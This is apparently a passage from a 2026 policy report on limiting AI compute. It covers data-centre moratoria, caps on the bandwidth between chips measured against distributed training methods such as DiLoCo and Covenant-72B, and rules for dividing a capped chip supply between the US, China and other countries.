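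Politicians have restricted data centres for reasons largely unrelated to the size of training runs. On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project seeking to connect to the state's main power grid, and said that none could proceed until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres.

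The audit covers power, water, subsidies, noise and ownership, but not how many chips a project will hold or what they will be used for. The pause applied to data centres of any size, including those for cloud storage and cryptocurrency (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification and Audit*, 2026). Projects with their own power supply and no grid connection were probably exempt, so a developer could still have built a very large AI site.

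Sites that already had a connection could also keep growing. Oracle had received six of the eight buildings at Abilene by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, in the middle of the pause. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project* that the state's environmental agency, which had stopped issuing permits in September, resumed normal reviews on 16 November.

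ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). About 95% of projects answered its questions. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects to let it publish their answers, but only six had agreed by 3 December. It dropped its request for exact coordinates, hoping to persuade others. Inspectors enforcing a facility limit would need those coordinates, though they could keep them confidential. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium of her own.

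A bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in Congress in March 2026 would stop the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", according to the text quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. The pause would last until Congress passed an AI law that addressed energy bills, the environment, lost jobs and federal oversight, and that explicitly lifted the pause. The quoted text sets no threshold in chips, FLOP/s or megawatts, and it is unclear whether the owner of an existing data centre could install faster chips.

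The bill has gained support but has little chance of becoming law soon. *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium. In November, leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new data centers* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

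Opponents of a moratorium on new data centres include the data-centre industry, which warns of lost jobs and slower internet services, and Senator John Fetterman, who says it would hand China the lead in AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that broad bans on new data centres are poorly reasoned, because these would also slow the spread of existing AI. If AI research became dangerous enough to justify slowing it down, they would want companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and useful applications.

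Existing data centres could also gain computing power under a building ban. An owner who replaced the H100s in a 100-megawatt data centre with B200s would raise its computing power from about 68,000 H100-equivalents to 120,000, without a new building or a larger grid connection.

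## Limiting the connections between chips

A limit on connections leaves a company's chips in place but makes it hard to use them together for one large training run. Each chip could exchange data quickly with a small group of others and only slowly with the rest. Inference could continue inside each group, because a chatbot's questions and answers contain far less data than the updates that chips exchange in training.

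### What chips exchange during training

Developers divide a training run among chips in three ways, which they usually combine.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the training text. After each batch, every group calculates a gradient, or suggested change, for each weight. The groups average their gradients so the copies stay identical, then start the next batch.

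Pipeline parallelism splits the model into blocks of layers and gives each group of chips one block. Each group passes the intermediate values for each token (a word or part of a word) to the group holding the next block. During the backward pass, a similar amount of data travels the other way.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside each layer among chips. The chips have to combine their partial results in every layer, usually twice on the forward pass and twice on the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs about 400 exchanges per batch. Engineers normally keep this traffic inside one server or rack, where links are fastest. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 server connects eight chips, each at 450 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, and a GB200 rack connects 72 newer chips at 900 GB/s. Links between servers in a cluster often run at 50 GB/s (400 gigabits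 per second) per chip.

Scher and Thiergart based their estimates of training traffic on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 H100s, and each batch took about 6.2 seconds. The table shows the traffic in and out of one such group. The pipeline figure was calculated from the same run, but for a larger model in which each group holds a block the size of Llama.

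| Task | What leaves or enters the group | Speed needed in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A 16-bit gradient for every weight, about 810 GB per batch | 131 GB/s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 16,384 numbers for each token | About 0.7 GB/s |
| Inference | The tokens themselves, at 17 bits each | At most 85 kilobytes per second |

Ordinary data-parallel training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. An interconnect limit would have to fall between those two levels.

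### Fixed groups

The best-known proposal would keep a chip's communication with chips outside a pre-authorised group below 1 GB/s. It came from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, according to Ansari. A related design, the "Fixed Set", would let each chip communicate at full speed only with a chosen list of other chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets as one way to make exported hardware less useful in restricted regions.

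Scher and Thiergart propose limiting groups of 128 chips to about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) in each direction, which is 8,000 times lower than 1 GB/s. They estimated that an efficient distributed run would need about 13 megabytes per second and set the limit roughly 100 times lower, which still leaves enough bandwidth for text inference.

A group of chips that could not exchange data with other groups would be nearly useless for frontier training. For example, 128 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would need more than 600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a 16-chip threshold that would apply regardless of the speed of the links between chips.

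Anyone setting a limit of 1 GB/s also has to specify whether it applies to each chip or to the whole group. If each of 128 chips could send 1 GB/s, the group could send 128 GB/s, almost exactly what Llama's ordinary data-parallel training required. If the whole group had to share 1 GB/s, the same training would run more than 100 times slower.

The United States tried a looser limit on link speed in its 2022 export rule, which led Nvidia to make the A800 and H800. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the government dropped that limit because it was too easy to get around. The rule slowed all of a chip's links slightly, whereas a fixed group of chips would have fast links within the group and very slow links to anything outside it.

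### Chips, firmware or cables

Regulators could impose the limit in a chip's circuits, in its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) or in the data centre's network.

| Where the limit sits | How inspectors would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip circuits | Approve the design and test samples from the factory | Takes years and misses existing chips |
| Firmware | Confirm that each chip runs an approved, signed version | A skilled owner might replace or alter it |
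| Cables and switches | Inspect the network and watch it with cameras | The owner can rewire it |

Al Ramiah and colleagues expect limits inside the chip to be the most durable, but such limits would need several years of research and the manufacturers' cooperation. Chips could also log which other chips they had communicated with. The H100 already has counters that measure traffic over its links, but Ansari warns that Nvidia designed them for finding faults and that firmware can access them. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits on outside infrastructure as achievable in the near term.

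A fixed set would also need rules for replacing failed chips. If about 9% of GPUs fail each year, a group of 128 would lose 11 or 12. Someone would have to authorise the replacements, and anyone who could forge that authorisation could join groups.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to start with limits on the network, which would work with existing chips and could be ready in less than two years. Each group of chips would connect to the outside through a switch with slow and fast settings. Inspectors would confirm the setting with cameras and random visits, so they would not need to see the model, its data or its code. They would also have to monitor the supply of network equipment, in case someone sold a fast cable as a slow one.

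The fast setting is needed because loading Llama through a 1 Mb/s link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could use each opening to exchange training updates, but at Llama's pace the groups would train separately for about 28,000 batches between openings. The research Scher and Thiergart cite reported good results with gaps of 500 batches.

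Hidden connections are a more serious problem. Researchers have efficiently trained a model with a billion weights over links of 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone. A concealed radio could therefore be used to evade the limit if inspectors checked only cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

Limits on cables are easy to reverse. Governments could relax them without making new chips if large training runs became safe, but a country that left an agreement could also quickly restore its fast connections.

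### How long an exchange takes

The delay from a slow link follows from a simple division:

**time per exchange = size of the update ÷ combined speed of the links**

An update to a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, is 2,000 GB. Sending it over one 1 GB/s link takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If each batch takes six seconds to compute, as it did for Llama, exchanging updates after every batch would make training more than 300 times slower.

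Adding links shortens the exchange proportionally. It takes about 16 seconds with 128 links, one for each chip in a group, and two seconds with 1,000 links.

Exchanging updates less often also reduces the delay. If a group trains on 100 batches before each exchange, one 1 GB/s link adds an average of 20 seconds per batch. Compressing the update to a hundredth of its size would cut that to 0.2 seconds. The group could then lose almost no time by calculating while the data travelled. But it is difficult to keep the finished model as good as one trained with constant exchange.

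### What distributed training has achieved

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, is the basis for much of this work. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, usually one batch per step, and then reports how far its weights have moved:

**shared update = average of (each group's weights before the round − its weights after the round)**

A second calculation applies this update to the shared model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates. Google found that this produced better models than simply averaging the weights. In early tests on models with 150 million weights, training with updates exchanged every 500 steps worked about as well as normal training. Another team scaled the method to 1.1 billion weights and got slightly worse results with exchanges every 125 steps.

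The first version of DiLoCo reduced the total data sent but still sent each update in one burst. A legal limit would restrict the speed of that burst. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips continue calculating, so they can do the same work over a slower link.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which also lets each group continue when another falls behind or breaks down. Google used eight groups to train models with up to 9 billion weights, and the models matched those trained normally. In a test with 5 billion weights, the method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In a simulation of breakdowns among 1.2 million chips, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% under ordinary data-parallel training that could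 drop failed chips.

Google's results give companies a commercial reason to improve these methods even if no government limits the connections between their chips. The method also worked with two generations of Google's chips in one run, which could help someone with a mix of smuggled hardware.

The largest documented training run over the internet was much larger than Google's tests but far smaller than frontier runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the run, which trained a model with 72 billion weights, and in March called it the largest collaborative run of its kind. Any participant with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave during training. The FLOP totals below assume six calculations per weight for each token.

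| Run | Weights | Training tokens | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, 5-billion-weight test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

If Fithian's estimate of GPT-6 Astra's chips and training time is right and the chips were H100s, training it took more than 800 times as much computation as training Covenant-72B. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed Covenant-72B.

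Covenant's participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values and kept the rest to add to later updates. With 2 bits for each value and 12 to record its position, an update came to about 2 GB, compared with 144 GB for the whole model at 16 bits. Each participant also downloaded the other participants' selected updates, so downloads were larger than uploads.

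Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the models used different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow links. They are still strong evidence that internet training is not limited to tiny models.

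At lower speeds, developers have to give up some efficiency or some quality. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested connections of 100 and 200 Mb/s. Letting chips calculate without waiting to exchange data made training much faster but produced a worse model. Adding an exchange that the chips had to wait for recovered much of the lost quality but left them idle for longer.

### Which limits would still slow training?

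The next table applies these methods to a model with a trillion weights. It shows the average time needed per batch to send updates out of a group of 128 chips. Sending that takes less than about six seconds could overlap with calculation at Llama's pace.

| Method | 1 GB/s for each chip | 1 GB/s for the group | 1 Mb/s for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full update after every batch | 16 seconds | 33 minutes | 185 days |
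| Full update every 100 batches | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds | 44 hours |
| Covenant's compression, every 30 batches | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 2 hours |
| 100-fold compression, every 100 batches | Under 0.01 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 27 minutes |

The last row uses the savings that Scher and Thiergart thought were probably possible. Nobody has published a run of this size with either form of compression, and downloads from many groups would make the times longer.

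If the methods scale, a limit of 1 GB/s would not stop distributed training, even if a whole group had to share it. Pipeline parallelism might also fit under that limit, since it needs about 0.7 GB/s in the Llama example. The stricter limit of 1 Mb/s would still make training hundreds of times slower. Scher and Thiergart calculate that pipeline parallelism under this limit would process about 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Llama's training processed 2.6 million per second.

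The size of each group matters as well as the speed of its links. To use 100,000 H100s, a violator would have to coordinate about 780 groups of 128. Google used at most 64 groups in its original DiLoCo tests and 16 in the Decoupled DiLoCo tests. Researchers might learn to combine hundreds of groups without harming the model, but Google's results do not show that this is possible.

Small groups also run short of memory. Training a trillion-weight model usually takes 16 terabytes. A group of 128 H100s has only about 10, but 128 B200s have more than 20. A limit on the number of chips per group would therefore weaken as chips gained memory, so regulators would probably want to cap each group's total memory too.

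Distributed training is a greater threat to limits on the size of a site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could carry out one 10-gigawatt run. That is fewer groups of chips than Google has tested, and each group would be an entire data centre with fast links inside. Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, but its *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says Microsoft, Google and others are already building large sites that they can connect.

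Companies have reasons other than avoiding regulation to connect their sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that it is hard to find five gigawatts of power in one place. If governments let companies train across connected sites for this reason, they would have to monitor the connections or accept that limiting the size of each site does little to limit the size of a training run.

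### Do interconnect limits have lasting value?

Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term value of fixed groups "increasingly questionable". They point to Google's hundredfold reduction in bandwidth and to how hard it is to notice when someone has split a forbidden run into smaller tasks. They would use fixed groups only alongside measures that track or limit total computation.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They doubt that distributed training will improve enough to close the gap between training updates and inference tokens, though they expect regulators to have to revise the limit. The hundredfold reduction Google reported is a strong objection to a limit of 1 GB/s, but a limit of 1 Mb/s could remain effective because ordinary training of Llama needs about a million times that bandwidth. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reported its trade-offs at speeds at least 100 times higher than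 Scher and Thiergart's limit.

Changes in training methods could undermine the limit more than better compression would. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, so the limit would allow it inside each group. But the groups would need the updated weights, and sending a large model over a 1 Mb/s link would be slow. A developer could deliver new weights each time the fast connection opened, so the groups' usefulness for this kind of training would depend partly on how often it opened.

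The limit would also become less effective if legitimate users needed to move more data. Images and video need far more bandwidth than text, and faster chips produce more tokens per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest reserving some groups of chips for images and video and supervising those groups more closely. Otherwise, regulators would have to raise the limit for everyone, which would make hidden training easier.

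*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that train across their own sites and communities that train over the internet. Inspectors could check cables at a company's known data centres, but participants in a community like Covenant could join without anyone's approval, so governments would first have to find them. A network limit therefore works best after a chip census, unless manufacturers have built the limit into the chips.

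Nobody has established a limit that would block frontier training without harming other high-performance computing. In April 2026 Ansari reported that the literature contained no quantitative analysis of such a limit. Scher and Thiergart come close, but they compare training only with text inference and call their number illustrative. The 2026 papers on Covenant-72B, Decoupled DiLoCo and Factored Gossip DiLoCo measure AI training over slow links but do not test scientific programs.

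To find a threshold that would stop frontier training but allow other work, researchers would have to run both under the same limits and measure how much each slowed down. Many scientific simulations also exchange data constantly between chips, so a limit low enough to stop training might stop them too. If so, governments would have to exempt scientific clusters and check by other means that nobody was training frontier models on them.

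## Dividing a limited supply among countries and companies

A government that caps chip production or holdings also has to decide who gets the chips the cap allows. Under the same cap, the chips can be divided in a way that preserves one country's lead, erases it, or favors the highest bidders.

### Rules for sharing a limit

| Rule | Who gains most | What it costs | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
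| Present shares | The United States and its cloud companies | Countries that are behind stay behind | Buying chips, or declaring chips that don't exist, before the baseline date |
| Equal shares | Countries far below the ceiling | The largest holders must give up chips | Storing chips in a friendly country |
| Shares by population | India and China | Some chips go where there is too little power to run them | Renting the allowance to a richer country |
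| Shares by output | Rich countries | Poor countries get little | Choosing a flattering measure of output |
| Auction | The richest bidders, and whoever receives the payments | Universities and small companies drop out | Buying permits to keep them from rivals |
| Tradable permits | Holders with permits to spare | A registry has to check every sale | Selling permits while secretly keeping the chips |
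| Shared international pool | Researchers and countries with few chips | Members must pay for the pool and guard it | Disguising forbidden training as an approved project |

One way to divide a limited supply is by present shares, which economists call grandfathering. A freeze and an equal percentage cut both do this, and both keep the ratio between any two holders the same. A government can also aim for a ratio it chooses. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that the United States keep a fixed advantage over China in computing power, whereas the Biden administration tried to make the advantage as large as possible.

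The size of an equal share depends on who counts as a party. If the 193 members of the United Nations divided 20.2 million H100-equivalents equally, each country would get about 105,000, regardless of its size. Many would have no use for that many chips and could rent their allowance to foreign companies, much as some countries earn money by registering foreign ships.

The United States has about 4% of the world's people and about a quarter of its economic output at market exchange rates. China has roughly a sixth of each. The United States would therefore get about 0.8 million of the same 20.2 million if they were divided by population, or 5 million if they were divided by output. China would get about 3.4 million either way. China would probably insist on adjusting output for local prices, because its economy is larger than America's by that measure.

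If chips are auctioned, officials don't have to judge who deserves them, but they still have to decide who receives the money. Esposito and Sergi (2026) explain in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that the US government already collects some of the value of scarce access through a 25% tariff on each shipment of H200s to China.

Tradable permits let the final division of chips differ from the original one. If China received permits for three million chips but could obtain only one million, it could sell its permits for the other two million to American cloud companies. The chips would then go to the buyers who valued them most. But trading could undo a balance that two governments had negotiated for their security, so they might allow sales only within each country.

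A shared pool avoids some of these disputes by giving countries time on the chips instead of ownership. A pool with a tenth of the world's stock would hold about two million H100-equivalents, more than the largest site today. Members would probably have to spread the chips over several countries, partly because a host country could seize those on its territory.

### A freeze, a 50% cut and equal ceilings

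Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which Koopmanschap and Barten also use, are the best available starting point. In the next table, every company that Epoch names counts as American, which is nearly correct. The equal ceilings are 7.85 million so that the United States gives up as many chips as under the 50% cut. All holdings are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | American lead over China |
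|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 15.7 | 1.12 | 3.36 | 14 times |
| 50% cut for all | 7.85 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 14 times |
| Equal ceilings for the US and China | 7.85 | 1.12, with room to grow to 7.85 | 3.36, with no ceiling | 7 times, then shrinking |

A 50% cut would reduce the American lead over China from 14.6 million to 7.3 million, but the ratio between the two countries would stay the same. Both could still carry out large training runs. A six-month run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires 160,000 H100s, so the United States could do 49 at once and China three.

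With equal ceilings, China could increase its holdings sevenfold, but it would struggle to do so alone. McGuire's middle forecast is that China will produce roughly a million H100-equivalents in 2027. At that rate, China would need almost seven years to reach the ceiling, even if no chips wore out. American companies would have to give up more than enough chips to fill the gap at once, so the US government could control how quickly China reached the ceiling by deciding whether to sell it those chips or destroy them.

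Governments could also set the ceiling at China's current level of 1.12 million, which would require the United States to give up 93% of its chips. In practice, governments bargaining over the height of an equal ceiling would largely be negotiating how long the American lead lasts.

Parity also changes the risk of cheating, because a country that starts level can pull ahead without first having to catch up. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, an agreement holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. The paper finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a cheater would need a sufficiently long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a few months' lead were enough, equal ceilings would be fair but unstable.

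### How uncertain ownership changes the result

The estimate of 1.12 million covers chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies, but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting through overseas clouds supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If owned and smuggled chips supply the other three-fifths, the rented share comes to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. This figure is rough because the two estimates were made almost a year apart.

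| What counts as China's | Million H100-equivalents | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips attributed to Chinese companies | 1.12 | 14 times |
| Those plus smuggled chips, median estimate | 1.78 | 9 times |
| Those plus smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.72 | 6 times |
| Attributed, smuggled (median) and rented chips | About 3 | 5 times |

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which counts all the computing power available to Chinese firms, forecasts a similar American lead of six or seven times in 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls more strictly.

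Hidden chips would make a percentage cut unequal. Suppose China declared 1.12 million H100-equivalents, gave up half, and secretly kept another 660,000 that had been smuggled in. It would still have 1.22 million, so its real cut would be 31%, compared with 50% for a United States that declared all its chips. With the high estimate of smuggling, China's real cut would be only 21%. An amnesty could let China add the smuggled chips to its declared baseline, but that would reward the smugglers' customers with a larger allowance.

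Equal ceilings do not depend on a baseline, so errors in the data matter less at the start. The same 660,000 hidden chips would be 8% of a ceiling of 7.85 million chips, but 59% of a ceiling of 1.12 million. Under the lower ceiling, inspectors would have to find them.

The rule governments choose would also affect how each side wanted to count rented chips. Under a freeze, China would want the chips it rents included in its baseline because they would raise its allowance. Under an equal ceiling, it would want them counted toward their owners' totals, which would leave it more room. The United States would have the opposite preferences.

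American holdings are uncertain too. Some of the 3.36 million chips listed for everyone else belong to smaller American companies and laboratories. The error Epoch AI corrected in April was about a million H100-equivalents, nearly as large as its whole estimate for Chinese companies.

### Goldstein and Salib's case for a threat

A freeze or a proportional cut would keep China far behind. In October, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so they think it would refuse either one. They concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

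Goldstein and Salib wrote soon after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower frontier development. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also advised that democracies stop selling China advanced chips and keep their lead "as large as possible". If Goldstein and Salib are right, China would reject a permanent agreement on those terms, but it might accept equal ceilings, or a freeze followed by equal ceilings from a fixed date.

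*Agreements Have a Clock* gives some support to the idea that a push is needed. In its model, both countries gain from mutual restraint, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium because neither country would do better by slowing down alone. Two governments could therefore keep racing even if both would prefer an agreement.

A threat would work only if China needed something the United States could withhold, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Chinese officials say publicly that China has no interest in American chips. Analysts there privately admit that Chinese AI companies would suffer greatly without them, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, combined with ending H200 licences, would increase the American lead in 2027 from six times to 12 times.

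The main objection is that China can retaliate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by NDTV, points to Chinese export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones. He adds that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. China used its control of rare earths to make President Trump lower tariffs in 2025. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in November to maintain the resulting truce, which was due to expire in January.

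American leverage may also be temporary. Rhodium Group projects that, under strict enforcement, the American lead in 2030 would be 17-fold if China's chip production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly. A threat made in 2027 would probably be more frightening than the same threat in 2030, though it would also give China another reason to build its own factories.

Some threats would also carry more weight than others. China has bought few of the H200s it may legally import, so it would lose little if Washington banned them. Rented chips matter much more to China, and Washington has already restricted them with the November rule without getting any limit in return. Washington could still offer to relax that rule as part of a deal, but Beijing would have to believe that a divided administration and a hostile Congress would keep the promise.

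Other proposals rely on incentives. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, in return for restraint. In one of the invented scenarios in Scher and Thiergart, the United States has about 80% of the world's chips and agrees to inspections that apply mostly to itself. China might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of American economic gains. These arrangements would share benefits without moving any chips, but China would depend on the United States to keep providing those benefits.

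### Where the two governments stand

Chinese scholars doubt that a slowdown would be mutual. Hindustan Times reports that they expect American politicians who slow their own companies to impose a slowdown on China as well, because their opponents would otherwise accuse them of letting China win. They also think there is too much distrust for the two leaders to agree on bold principles.

An opinion article in the Jewish World Review says the difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not "another name for holding China back". The risks get plenty of attention in China, where monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. According to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, when another American writer mentioned US-Soviet arms control to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied, "That did not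 end well for the Soviet Union". Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people whose views were reported by foreign writers, so it is a weak guide to what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

China's official statements are friendlier but vaguer. In Shenzhen in November, President Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is compatible with almost any division of chips.

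American officials have been clearer about wanting to stay ahead. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was second in AI and that "we want to make sure that we keep that lead". After the Shenzhen summit, he told CNBC that the understanding on military AI would not affect competition between the two countries, The Straits Times reported.

Their meetings have produced ways to talk about AI, and no limits on it:

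- **25 September, Washington.** The two governments agreed to continue a dialogue and to discuss a way of notifying each other about AI incidents. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.
- **Mid-November, Shenzhen.** Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng planned to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line. Earlier talks between them had produced little that was tangible, according to L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).
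- **19 November, Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi agreed on unspecified guardrails and on human involvement in military decisions.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September meeting that many groups might not take up the idea of slowing development until one of the two governments treated it as at least possible. The center thinks self-interest is enough for cooperation, even without mutual trust.

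AI Futures Project argues that the United States could also begin alone with domestic rules, which would slow China too because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to exploit. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that domestic rules can raise global risk, because a leader that advances more slowly than the follower can through its own research will be overtaken unless it finishes first.

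### Which companies would gain

Once a country has its share, it has to divide it among companies. Any cap that makes chips scarce will raise the price of using them, and the allocation rule determines who gets the extra money. If the rent for one H100 rose by a dollar an hour, its owner would gain $8,760 in a year of constant use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a freeze that raised rents by that much could bring them about $125 billion more a year from chips they already had. The government could collect much of that money through an auction.

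Grandfathering would also make it hard to start a company, because a newcomer could get chips only from its future competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with proposals to slow frontier development. That complaint fits chip quotas even better, because quotas restrict supply, as cartels do.

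An auction would open the market to newcomers, but established companies could still outbid them. Suppose a newcomer could earn $2 billion with a block of chips, and competition from it would cost an established company $3 billion. The established company would pay up to $3 billion to keep the chips from the newcomer, even if it left them idle. A regulator could respond by capping each bidder's purchases, reserving some permits for universities and small companies, or cancelling unused permits. A competition authority would object to idle chips, though a regulator concerned only with dangerous training might accept them.

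Governments could start with current shares and change them gradually. If 10% of chips wore out each year and the government auctioned the right to replace them, 41% of the original permits would have been auctioned at least once after five years. Existing owners would have time to adjust, and newcomers would know when permits would become available.

If chips could run only approved models, officials would control who could compete as well as how much hardware each company had. They already have some of this power. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how American authorities use export controls to decide which models companies may release to the public and which they may offer only to approved users. It adds that China is moving towards a similar system, in which its most capable models would be closed. A hardware lock would make such decisions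 much harder to evade, so the monopolies that Fithian and his colleagues fear would last as long as the list of approved models stayed short.

### Countries with few chips

In the worked example, the column for everyone else includes every country except the United States and China. A freeze would hold these countries at a low level they had no part in choosing. Equal ceilings for the two leaders would leave the other countries free to grow, but both leaders would worry about chips moving into friendly countries and would probably want ceilings for those countries too.

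Countries with little power or leverage over AI development would have little say under the agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The council is meant to stay small so that it can act quickly, but it could later add countries with significant power or leverage over AI development. By that standard, the Netherlands and South Korea have a stronger claim to a seat than India or Nigeria, because they control parts of the chip supply chain.

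The rivalry between the United States and China currently gives poorer countries some bargaining power. When Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, Washington hurried to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV. At the BRICS summit in September, Xi proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies, Hsiao reported. China also hosts the planned World AI Cooperation Organization, which was agreed at a Shanghai conference in July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). If both powers capped their chips, they would have fewer to offer abroad. Free models would still help, but countries need chips to run them.

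Countries that host data centres for foreigners, such as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, would gain from a freeze based on where chips are and lose from one based on who uses them. According to ChinaTalk, all four were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Since November, American exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to these countries and to Brazil. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes this as an attempt to curb Chinese access without antagonising Beijing too much.

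The withdrawn American framework placed even friendly countries in different tiers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland more generously. Rich countries could get many chips even without a large national allowance. Another Carnegie Endowment article (2025) calculated that the framework's company limits could have let many hundreds of thousands of chips go to the Gulf states. A country with neither money nor powerful allies would benefit more from a guaranteed minimum or time on a shared pool of chips than from permits it could not afford to use.

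## Effects on legitimate uses of AI chips

Most AI chips are probably used for something other than developing frontier models. A limit on hardware therefore also affects hospitals, laboratories, businesses and chatbot users, and how much it affects each group depends on which limit a government chooses.

### What AI chips do today

At the end of 2025 the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta's frontier laboratory) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million were running if installation took three months, which would put the five developers' share at 38%. If installation took six months, 12 million were running and the share was 51%.

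Epoch AI does not break down the rest. It probably includes smaller language-model companies, people running models that anyone can download, and systems that recommend posts, generate images, control robots or study proteins.

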